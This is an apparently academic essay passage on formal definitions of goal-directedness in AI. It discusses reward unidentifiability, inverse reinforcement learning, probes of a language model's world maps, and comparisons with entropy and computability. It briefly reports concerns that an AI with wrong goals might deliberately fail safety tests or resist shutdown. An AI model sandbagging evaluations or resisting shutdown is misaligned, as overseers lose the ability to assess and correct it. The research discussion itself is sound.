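In all the theorems so far, the observer knows what counts as success. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer knows the policy perfectly, but not the goal or how rationally the system pursues it. They describe a system as a reward function together with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Different pairs can produce the same policy. A mouse that always goes to the cheese might, for example:

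- want cheese and plan well
- hate cheese and always do the opposite of what it should
- want nothing and follow a fixed rule
- find it rewarding to make exactly the moves it makes.

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, does not help. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A pair whose planner ignores the reward can be close to this minimum, because it adds almost nothing to the policy. An accurate account of a person's wishes and biases contains more information than the person's behaviour does, so it is probably more complex. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy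 unchanged and takes only a few extra symbols.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The basic ambiguity does not depend on this part. More observation need not resolve the ambiguity, because a mouse that hates cheese but always does what it least wants acts like a rational mouse that loves cheese in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions about the goal or the planner, and cannot get these from the behaviour.

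The behavioural definitions already contain such assumptions in their models of mistakes. Even so, an observer using MEG or the agents-and-devices definition cannot distinguish an agent that seeks cheese because it loves it from one that hates cheese but perversely seeks it, unless the observer excludes agents that do worse than chance at achieving their goals.

Goals become much easier to identify if the observer knows that the system plans perfectly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why an observer may fail to find the reward function. One is that different reward functions can express the same preferences. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each does not change what an optimal agent does. A constant reward function is also compatible with any behaviour. No experiment can remove these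 ambiguities.

The other reason is that one environment may not test the agent's preferences. Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest path to a square with cheese. It might also like a cracker on another square, but not enough to make a detour. If walls make the path to the cheese much longer, the mouse may go to the cracker instead, which shows it values both.

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments freely can find the reward of every state to any accuracy, up to the choice of unit and zero. The observer first has the mouse choose between states to find the best and the worst, then offers it a choice between staying in some other state and a gamble between those two. If the mouse prefers a cracker to a 60 per cent chance of cheese, but an 80 per cent chance of cheese to the cracker, the cracker's value is between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where no food is 0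 and cheese is 1. Each further choice can halve the range.

One environment can test many states at once, so about 20 environments are enough for 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01. A single environment can be much less informative. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a maze with 100 squares, where the largest reward was 10, and even the best of many single-maze methods had an average worst error of more than 5.

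Their proof assumes that the agent is optimal in every environment and knows how each one works, that its rewards depend only on the state, and that the observer sees its whole policy. Arghal and colleagues doubt that assumptions of this kind hold for agents based on language models. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why optimality matters so much, since a mouse that isn't optimal might choose the cracker by mistake.

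### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

An observer may know a system's utility function and still be unable to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI maximises a known utility according to some causal model, and that the AI is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment. The observer has also seen those effects, and tries to predict what the AI will do when something changes.

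Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose recovery also depends on blood pressure. Hospitals want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Bellot and colleagues build two causal models that agree exactly on everything that happened in training. For the new patients, one model gives recovery rates of 20 per cent with A and 80 per cent with B, while the other gives 80 per cent with A and 40 per cent with B. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has, and so cannot predict its choice.

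Under the theorem, an observer can rule out treatment A in this example if two probabilities from training add up to more than 1: the probability that a patient on B has healthy blood pressure and recovers, and the probability that a patient on A has healthy blood pressure and does not recover. Here they are 0.4 and 0.2, so the observer cannot rule out A, and the corresponding test does not rule out B either. But suppose 90 per cent of patients already had healthy blood pressure, and B cured all of these patients while A cured only a third. The probabilities would then be 0.9 and 0.6, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

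The condition is exact, in that whenever it fails for a decision, some model fits the training data and makes that decision optimal. The observer can rule out more if the AI is also grounded in other environments, but can rule out nothing if the AI knows that something has changed but not how.

Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder still. The AI might have learned to pursue something that only correlates with recovery. If the observer knows nothing about the correlation, behaviour in training does not narrow down what the AI will do later. If the observer knows that the AI's measure indicates health in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the patient has recovered, behaviour in training does narrow it down, though less than if the goal were certain.

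These limits are compatible with Richens and Everitt's theorem because the observers have different data. Bellot and colleagues' observer has seen the agent in one or a few environments, while Richens and Everitt's has seen the agent's policy after every change in a large class.

### What probes found in a language model

The theorems do not show where in a network to look for a world model or a plan. Arghal and colleagues looked inside GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated to a goal on grids drawn in text. They used five grid sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floors to mazes. For each combination, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect the model's performance.

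The model also succeeded in every run where it had to make a detour for a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and 98.7 per cent of its moves in those runs were optimal. The useless keys described earlier lowered its success rate slightly. On grids with two equally short routes, it reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs when one route contained a key and in 75.5 per cent when neither did.

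Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations. One set of probes predicted what was in each square of the grid. A small neural network was right about 70 per cent of the time, and 75.7 per cent of the time on 11 by 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent. The decoded maps showed the goal and the model's own position in roughly the right places, usually blurred over several squares, but showed walls poorly. The maps' accuracy fell from about 75 to 60 per cent after the model had written out its reasoning.

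To test whether the model acted on these maps, Arghal and colleagues compared its moves with the best moves on the decoded map and on the real grid. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were optimal on the decoded map, and about 87 per cent on the real grid. One would expect the opposite if the decoded map accurately showed what guided the model. They suggest that reducing a blurred goal to a single square loses information. The match improved when they allowed several possible positions, although this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal.

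The model's errors are more informative. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in mazes. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since two of the four moves often lead towards the goal in an open area. In a maze usually only one does, so a random move there would be right about a quarter of the time. This suggests that some errors, though probably fewer than 57.9 per cent, came from a mistaken map rather than a weak goal.

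Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. From activations after the reasoning, it got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent by guessing. Longer plans were easier to decode before the reasoning, but the probe got all five of the next moves right in only 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent by guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but far from a complete plan.

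A probe can accurately decode information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses it, the experimenters replaced activations with others from grids where the goal or the model's position was different. The model's choices changed only when they did this in all layers at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes worked had no effect, so the link between the decoded maps and the moves is still only a correlation.

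*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for the state that corresponds to pursuing a goal, rather than for a map or a plan. It cites the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, who require an agent to keep a goal until it achieves it or finds that it can't, and then drop it. A good candidate for an internal goal would have to persist and disappear in the same way.

Everitt and colleagues separate goals from abilities without examining the internal structure of the language models they test. In addition to the two-block tower task, they asked models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions, the model also had to build the towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. They separately tested the abilities needed to think of arrangements, evaluate them, choose one and build it.

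The resulting scores differed from task performance and were fairly consistent across tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. These models are now far out of date, so the method matters more than the ranking.

The method assumes that a system which can do each part of a task can also do the whole. If combining the parts is a separate ability, a low score may reflect a lack of that ability rather than of effort. Arghal and colleagues' decoded maps offer a different check, because they can suggest that a particular error came from a false belief. Neither method proves that a given behavioural score implies a given internal state, as a linking theorem would.

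### Comparison with theorems about entropy

Each theorem about agents in the table has a counterpart for entropy with similar inputs and a similar conclusion.

| Result about agents | Conditions | Conclusion | Nearest result about entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a policy for many goals to transition probabilities | Limited failure rate at deep goals | The error shrinks as depth grows | The Rényi entropies of several orders determine a distribution up to relabelling |
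| From policies after many changes to a causal model | Known utility, a large class of changes, a choice that does not affect the environment | Near-optimal adaptation and an approximate causal model are equivalent, with rare exceptions | All orders agree exactly when enough copies majorize, apart from ties |
| From a planner and a reward function to a policy | None on the planner | Many pairs give the same policy | Different entropies with different constraints give the same distribution |
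| From optimal policies in chosen environments to a reward function | Perfect planning and free choice of environments | The reward function is unique up to unit and zero | An ordering of equilibrium states determines the thermodynamic entropy up to unit and zero |
| From behaviour in training to choices after a change | Known utility and a correct model of training | The data limit the choices but may not determine them | The variational principle gives an upper bound on the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy |

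The comparison in the top row shows why many goals are needed. The distributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (5/12, 5/12, 1/6) have the same Rényi entropy of order 2, so that entropy alone cannot distinguish them. For three outcomes, adding the entropy of order 3 is enough to recover the probabilities, though not which outcome has which. Similarly, a mouse's choices about cheese reveal little about the ice, but its responses to a whole series of instructions reveal p. If the agent has a limited depth of goals, this recovery is only approximate, whereas recovery from the entropies is exact.

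The third row is an equally close match. When two entropies lead to the same distribution, Korbel's remedy is to find out which constraint has a physical meaning in the system. Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy has the same form, but it adds assumptions about what the system wants or how it reasons, and people may disagree about these even when they agree on all the physical facts.

Asymptotic equipartition makes the smoothed values of different entropies converge, and no theorem about agents here does the same for measures of goal-directedness. The world-model theorem uses the same mathematical fact as equipartition, that the number of successes in many independent tries is usually close to its average, but its result is a transition probability, not agreement between two measures. The closest result to such agreement is the special case in which the evidence per trial for an agent approaches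 MEG, which links two behavioural definitions.

The conditions also exclude different things. Equipartition fails for some sources with memory, as the Pólya urn shows, but many ordinary sources satisfy it. The world-model theorems exclude a system that pursues one fixed goal and cannot take instructions, such as the thermostat. They also help little with a system whose goals nobody knows, the case that worries AI safety researchers most.

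Richens and colleagues describe the environment, the goal and the policy as three elements, any two of which can help determine the third. Their theorem uses the policy and the goal to find out about the environment, while Amin and Singh use the policy and the environment to find out about the goal. An observer who has only the policy can use neither result, because each requires information that the other would provide.

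## Whether the definitions share a subject

Someone who knew everything about a system and its surroundings would not need a theorem to infer its internal states from its policy. A defender of the analogy can therefore also reply that, although the definitions of goal-directedness take different inputs in practice, those inputs may all be parts of one larger object that the definitions share.

### A complete causal model as the common input

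A causal model of the mouse on ice could include its nose, its brain and how it learns, as well as the ice and the cheese. One could calculate the mouse's policy from this model, and MEG requires no other information about the mouse. One could also move the cheese in the model, let the simulated mouse learn, and calculate its new policy, as Kenton and colleagues' definition requires. For Biehl and Virgo's definition, one keeps only the brain's states, the rule for changing them and the resulting actions. Each definition is therefore applied by calculating something from part of the complete model. The model does not contain the observer's choices, such as the utility function for MEG, but a defender can treat them as settings, like the order of a Rényi entropy.

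The definitions could still share a subject even though each uses a different part of the model. For example, the Rényi family includes both the Hartley entropy, which depends only on the number of possible outcomes, and the min-entropy, which depends only on the largest probability.

But any two properties of the same thing have a common input in this sense. A person's height and weight are both functions of a complete description of the body, but nobody regards them as two versions of one quantity. One could even connect them with a parameter t, using the formula (1 − t) × height in centimetres + t × weight in kilograms. At t = 1/2, someone who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg scores 120, and so does someone who is 150 cm tall and weighs 90 kg, but the score measures nothing of interest.

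Unlike height and weight, the Rényi entropies share much more than an input. They obey the same axioms, any other measure that obeys a suitable set of axioms is a weighted average of them, and their smoothed values per copy converge as the number of independent copies grows.

Some of the simplest axioms state which changes to the input make no difference. For example, relabelling the outcomes leaves the Rényi entropy of every order unchanged. The table shows whether three changes to the complete model can alter the result under each definition.

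| Change to the complete model | MEG | Adaptive policy | POMDP interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system works differently inside but would act the same in every environment | No | No | Yes |
| The system would act differently, but only in an environment it never meets | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cheese is on each side equally often instead of usually on the right, and the system stays the same | Yes | No | No |

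The first change could, for example, replace a machine that always goes left with another that does the same but has two internal states instead of one. The second could replace the mouse on ice with the clockwork toy. The third lowers the toy's MEG from 0.69 nats to zero. It doesn't affect the adaptive-policy verdict, which already depends on other positions of the cheese, or the POMDP interpretation, which doesn't depend on the real surroundings. No two columns of the table are the same, so the definitions differ even in which changes count as irrelevant.

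Additivity, the axiom Rényi relied on most, doesn't always hold for MEG. Suppose one mouse finds the cheese in 80 per cent of its trials and another, in a separate box, in 60 per cent. They score 0.193 and 0.020 nats, a total of 0.213. If we treat the two mice as one system whose utility is the sum of theirs, the score is only 0.165, because MEG then depends only on their combined success, and the best prediction gives each mouse a rate of 70 per cent. If the utility function may weight the mice differently, the score is 0.213 again. An additive measure may therefore be possible, but nobody has proposed axioms that all the definitions satisfy. The five tests in the literature review by Shimi and co-authors come closest, but they are too loosely worded to support a proof.

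The definitions agree on one kind of system. An ideal agent that has exact Bayesian beliefs, adapts to every change and always takes the single best action would satisfy them all. But they agree because the ideal agent is described by the requirements of each definition. Similarly, all Rényi entropies agree on distributions with equally likely outcomes, which on its own would be weak evidence that they form a family. Equipartition is stronger evidence because it starts from an ordinary biased coin and requires only repeated flips.

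### Explication and changing the subject

Philosophers can defend several definitions of one concept, without theorems to connect them, by treating each as an explication. Explication is the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, he wanted the replacement to be exact, similar to the old concept, fruitful in research and, other things being equal, simple. The replacement can still differ a lot from the old concept. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful to them. There is no single correct replacement, and different ones can coexist for different purposes.

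On this view, MEG and the adaptive-policy definition could both be good explications of goal-directedness. But Carnap also found cases in which one word covered more than one concept. Scientists say evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis probable, and also when it raises its probability. A test result that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 to 20 per cent confirms the disease only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap avoided this absurd result by pointing out that some of the assumptions are about one sense and some about the other.

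It is easy to make the same mistake about goals. One statement, which fits MEG, is that a system has a goal if that goal predicts what the system does. Another, which fits the adaptive-policy definition, is that a system with a goal will find new means when the old ones fail. Each sounds reasonable, but together they imply that the clockwork toy will turn left once the cheese is usually on the left.

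Carnap distinguished two concepts of probability, the degree to which evidence supports a statement and how often a property occurs in the long run. Both obey the usual axioms of probability but apply to different kinds of object, so concepts can share axioms without sharing a subject.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, puts the objection in general terms: an answer about one kind of thing does not answer a question about another. A person who wants to know whether a language model is pursuing a goal might raise this objection to a MEG score. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears when stated precisely was never a real one.

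Later writers have tried to show that a concept can change while its subject stays the same. Belleri's *'You're changing the subject'* examines three such attempts, based on what speakers can be reported as saying, what a concept is for, and what it refers to. She finds the same weakness in each. Defenders can always choose a broad description on which the subject stays the same, critics can always choose a detailed one on which it changes, and neither can prove that the other has chosen wrongly. For example, the concept of marriage still serves to classify unions in which two adults take on certain commitments, but its function has changed if it is described in more detail, with the society around it. Belleri concludes that one may dismiss the objection in its current forms, while still guarding against the misunderstandings that a new meaning can cause.

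If she is right, arguing about whether MEG and the adaptive-policy definition share a subject will not settle much. Both are broadly about whether a system acts for the sake of an outcome, but a more detailed description shows that they are about different facts. In *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, McPherson and Plunkett (2021) propose judging how much continuity is enough by the interests of the people involved. They consider whether people can still communicate smoothly, talk about what mattered to them, and draw the inferences they used to draw. A developer who infers from "it has a goal" that a system will find new means has good reason to distinguish the two definitions, while someone compiling a history of the field may not.

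*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) points out that even a revised concept that keeps its subject might leave the original problem unsolved. For example, a MEG score could be about a language model's goals without showing whether the model would resist being shut down.

### Two tests for a shared subject

One could test whether two definitions share a subject by asking whether they answer the same question. MEG, the adaptive-policy definition and the POMDP interpretation answer different questions, but so do Rényi entropies of different orders. A test strict enough to separate the definitions of goal-directedness would also separate the Rényi entropies.

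The test is more useful when someone says what the answer is for. Shimi's *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* describes several uses for a definition. One is to identify every system that could come to seek resources or self-preservation as means to its goals, so a system with little goal-directedness should never do this. Another is to identify systems to which the arguments about "mesa-optimizers" (learned systems that themselves search for ways to achieve an objective) apply, so a high degree of goal-directedness should be enough for those arguments to hold. A broad definition is safer for the first use because it must not leave out any dangerous system, and a narrow one is safer for the second because it must not include systems to which the arguments don't apply. A single definition can serve both uses only if the arguments apply to every system that could seek resources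 or self-preservation as means to its goals.

The other test is whether the result under one definition could be evidence for the result under another. Rényi entropies pass this test easily. For example, any distribution with a collision entropy of 1 bit must have a min-entropy between 0.5 and 1 bit.

How strongly behaviour indicates goal-directedness depends on which systems are around. Suppose half the things in a box are mice that go to the cheese wherever it is, and the rest are toys that roll only left or only right, in equal numbers. The cheese is on the right. If one of these things goes right every time, the probability that it is a mouse rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the box contains only toys, that probability stays at zero. Behaviour can also be poor evidence if a system has a reason to fake it. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately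 fail a safety test, because doing so helps it.

Height and weight pass this weaker version of the test, since tall people tend to be heavier. But a tall person can be light without either measurement being wrong, whereas if two measurements of the same quantity conflict, at least one must be wrong. When the toy on the ice gets the maximum MEG score and fails the adaptive-policy test, neither result is wrong, because the two measure different things. Two Rényi entropies are also different quantities, and they are united by the theorems that limit how they can differ.

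### How computability differs

Computability is the best example of definitions that look unrelated but turn out to agree. In the 1930s, mathematicians wanted to define which functions on whole numbers a mechanical procedure can calculate. Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. It can add two numbers, written as rows of strokes, by joining the rows. Kurt Gödel, building on work by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations, such as x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, which together define addition. Alonzo Church used rules for rewriting expressions, and represented the number two as an instruction to apply a function twice.

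All three definitions pick out the same functions. Mathematicians proved this by showing how to translate a calculation in one system into a calculation in another. Many took the agreement as a sign that the definitions had captured the idea of a mechanical procedure, although no theorem can prove this because the idea is informal.

No theorem of this kind is possible for MEG and the adaptive-policy definition, because they classify cases differently and translating between them cannot change that. The toy and the mouse on ice get the same MEG score, but only the mouse is an agent under the adaptive-policy definition.

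Even computability has more than one meaning for functions of real numbers. One standard definition lets a machine compare any real number with zero in a single step. Another gives the machine only better and better approximations of the number. The function that equals 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others is computable only under the first definition, and the exponential function only under the second. Whether definitions agree can therefore depend on the range of cases. The toy example does not rule out a theorem about a narrower class of systems, such as those that adapt well to many environments.

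### Is something missing from the definitions?

Abel and colleagues would say that the definitions seem to conflict because they leave some choices unstated. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach it. A bird flapping its wings is the source of its movement, for example, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. They argue that each of the four conditions depends on a further choice, and they call these choices together a reference frame. One choice is where to draw the boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that one can treat a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning system around a whole neural network or only its last few layers.

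On this view, a system's goal-directedness is like the speed of a passenger walking through a train, which has no definite value until someone specifies what it is relative to. This would explain why competent researchers disagree about the same system without any of them being wrong.

Physicists can convert a speed in one frame into a speed in another because they have defined frames and know how they are related. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train that moves at 30, the passenger's speed relative to the track is 31. Abel and colleagues, by contrast, acknowledge that they have no rigorous definition of a reference frame for agency. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though they mention usefulness for prediction as a candidate. Without a rule for conversion, knowing the verdict on the toy in one frame doesn't help determine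 the verdict in another. A new frame may also require a different input object, in which case the frame is not a parameter like the order of a Rényi entropy.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is an objective quantity to find in any frame. They argue partly that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin. Adding a condition always gives a slightly different goal, and several descriptions may predict behaviour equally well. They also cite a study by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task. A mouse may therefore reach a goal without representing it anywhere in its brain. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits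 a system, not a property of the system itself.

But fit can be objective. Whether a key fits a lock depends on the two objects, not on anyone's opinion. Likewise, everyone who calculates MEG from the same policy, causal model and utility function gets the same value. Experiments can also rule out some of the competing goals. If someone replaces the cheese with another piece and the mouse still runs to it, the mouse did not want only the original piece. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to accept such measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions clearly and use the measures where those assumptions are appropriate. It remains disputed whether the measures reveal a goal that the system has apart from any model of it.

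### One property, several or a loose cluster

Others think it is a mistake to seek a formal definition. In an online discussion of how to define goal-directedness, one researcher wrote that agency, like tables and democracy, has no formal definition. The researcher recommended treating such a concept as a loose cluster of traits, working out which traits are worth including, and then analysing each trait in the same way. Ngo's list of six traits has this form. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* describes a similar view held by the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who compares agency to Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of games, which have no single feature in common.

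The essay *Agency is not a natural kind* gives a reason to expect this, based on Derek Parfit's view that questions about whether someone is still the same person are really questions about other facts, which the idea of identity usefully summarises in ordinary cases. Agency may likewise summarise facts about how a system makes and carries out decisions. The summary works well for people, because these facts usually go together in them, but it could mislead us about AI.

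The argument's weakness is that many informal concepts later received formal definitions. Before the 1930s, "mechanical procedure" was as informal as "table" is now. The post's author replied to the researcher that goal-directedness probably has a core that one can adapt to different uses. Nobody has yet identified such a core, but that is as much a reason to keep looking as to stop.

Arghal and colleagues treat goal-directedness as one property that arises when beliefs, planning and choices of action interact. On this view, behaviour and internal states provide different evidence about that property, and each can correct the other. The history of temperature supports this approach. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at two fixed points can disagree at temperatures in between, yet physicists were right to think that both measured temperature, and they later defined temperature without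 reference to either liquid.

However, the thermometers differed only slightly, while definitions of goal-directedness can give opposite results for the toy. Physicists could also check thermometers against other facts, such as which way heat flows between two objects. There is no comparable check when evidence from behaviour conflicts with evidence from internal states about a goal, because nobody has specified the property except through the tests for it.

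The remaining possibility is that "goal-directedness" is one name for several properties, as Carnap thought "probability" was. This would explain why counterexamples are so easy to find and why conflicting verdicts could all be correct. A reader of *Agency is not a natural kind* wrote that something can be an agent in one sense of the word but not in another. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces a single verdict on agency with a profile of five features, which allows more detailed comparisons between systems: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. But goal-directedness is still a single entry in the profile, so anyone who thinks the word covers several properties would have to divide that entry.

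Dividing the concept into separately named properties could hide a reason they occur together. Another reader of *Agency is not a natural kind* argued that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept, especially for anything that can move, sense and handle things. An animal that pursued food well but never adapted would starve when the food moved, so selection favours both properties at once. But this explanation applies only to systems that have had to cope with change, and it is easy to build a toy that has one property without the other.
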